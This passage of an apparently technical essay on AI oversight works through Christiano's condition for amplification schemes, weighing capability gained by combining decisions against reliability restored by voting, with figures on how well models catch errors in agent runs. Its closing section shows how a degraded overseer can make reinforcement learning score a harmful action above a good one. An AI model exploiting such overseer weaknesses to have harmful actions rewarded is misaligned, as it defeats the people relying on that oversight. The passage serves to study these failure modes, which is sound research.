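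The 32 errors the checker missed make up 8% of all tasks, so a better c would help much more than a better r. General-purpose models may not provide a better c. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. When they used it to choose among several complete attempts, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs. Choosing among finished attempts works here because most attempts succeed, which wouldn't be true of much longer tasks.

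### Christiano's balance

Christiano's whole plan depends on a similar balance. If combining decisions multiplies the failure probability by R′ and a round of voting divides it by R, undoing the damage takes log R′ / log R rounds. At a cost of Δ in capability per round, that comes to Δ × log R′ / log R. The plan gains ground if this is less than Δ′, the capability gained from the combination, which is Christiano's condition in another form:

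Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Suppose that combining ten decisions raises capability by 10 points on some scale and makes failure ten times as likely, and that each round of voting halves the failure probability, as an advantage of 0.25 would. Restoring the original reliability then takes about 3.3 rounds. If each round lowers capability by 2 points, a full cycle of combining and voting gains about 3.4 points. If each round lowers it by 4 points, the cycle loses about 3.3 points.

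Christiano wasn't sure that anything could make up for the thinking time that agents lose to voting. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much time they can spend on it. Suppose that capability depends on the logarithm of thinking time, and that combining ten decisions is worth ten times as much thinking. If agents spend a share x of their time on checking, capability falls by log(1/(1−x)), and Christiano's condition reduces to R > 1/(1−x). Checking is therefore worthwhile if it removes a larger share of failures than the share of time it takes.

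Under the lottery rule, a vote removes a share of about 2*g* of rare failures, so it is worth at most that share of the agents' time. An advantage of 0.10 would justify spending up to 20%, and one of 0.38, the best average in the tests on olympiad proofs, up to 76%. The model overstates the plan's benefits because it treats ten short pieces of thinking as equal to one piece ten times as long, and they are rarely worth that much. If ten short pieces are worth only five times as much as one short piece, agents that spend half their time on checking need to cut failures by a factor of 2.7 instead of 2.

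The condition becomes much easier to meet if a vote reduces failures by more than a constant factor. Suppose a vote turns a failure probability ε into 3ε², and regaining the capability lost in the vote takes three combinations that each multiply the failure probability by ten. Together, they turn ε into 3,000ε², which is an improvement whenever ε is below one in 3,000. A failure probability of 0.01% becomes 0.003%, but 1% becomes 30%. Christiano thought a plan with this kind of vote was almost guaranteed to work if it started with reliable enough agents. The Towers of Hanoi vote is of this kind, since a lead of three turns ε into roughly ε³. The check on spreadsheets reduces errors by only a constant factor, about 15% however rare they are, if its rates stay the same.

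Christiano also noted that the people and training methods involved set a lower limit on the failure probability. If training always produces a new agent that fails once in 10,000 decisions, a more careful vote by its predecessors can't lower that rate.

Reinforcement learning relaxes the requirement, because an overseer who is rarely wrong barely changes an agent's average scores, but only up to a point. Suppose a good action deserves a score of 0.9 and a harmful one 0.2, and that a bad overseer gives the good action 0 and the harmful one 1. If the overseer starts out bad 1% of the time, one tenfold combination raises this to 9.6%. The average scores are then 0.81 and 0.28, still a safe margin. After two combinations the overseer is bad 63% of the time, and the harmful action scores 0.71 against 0.33 for the good one. The harmful action scores higher once the overseer is bad more than 41%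 of the time. If the two actions deserve 0.9 and 0.85, the worse one scores higher above 4.8%, so a single combination is enough to mislead the agent.
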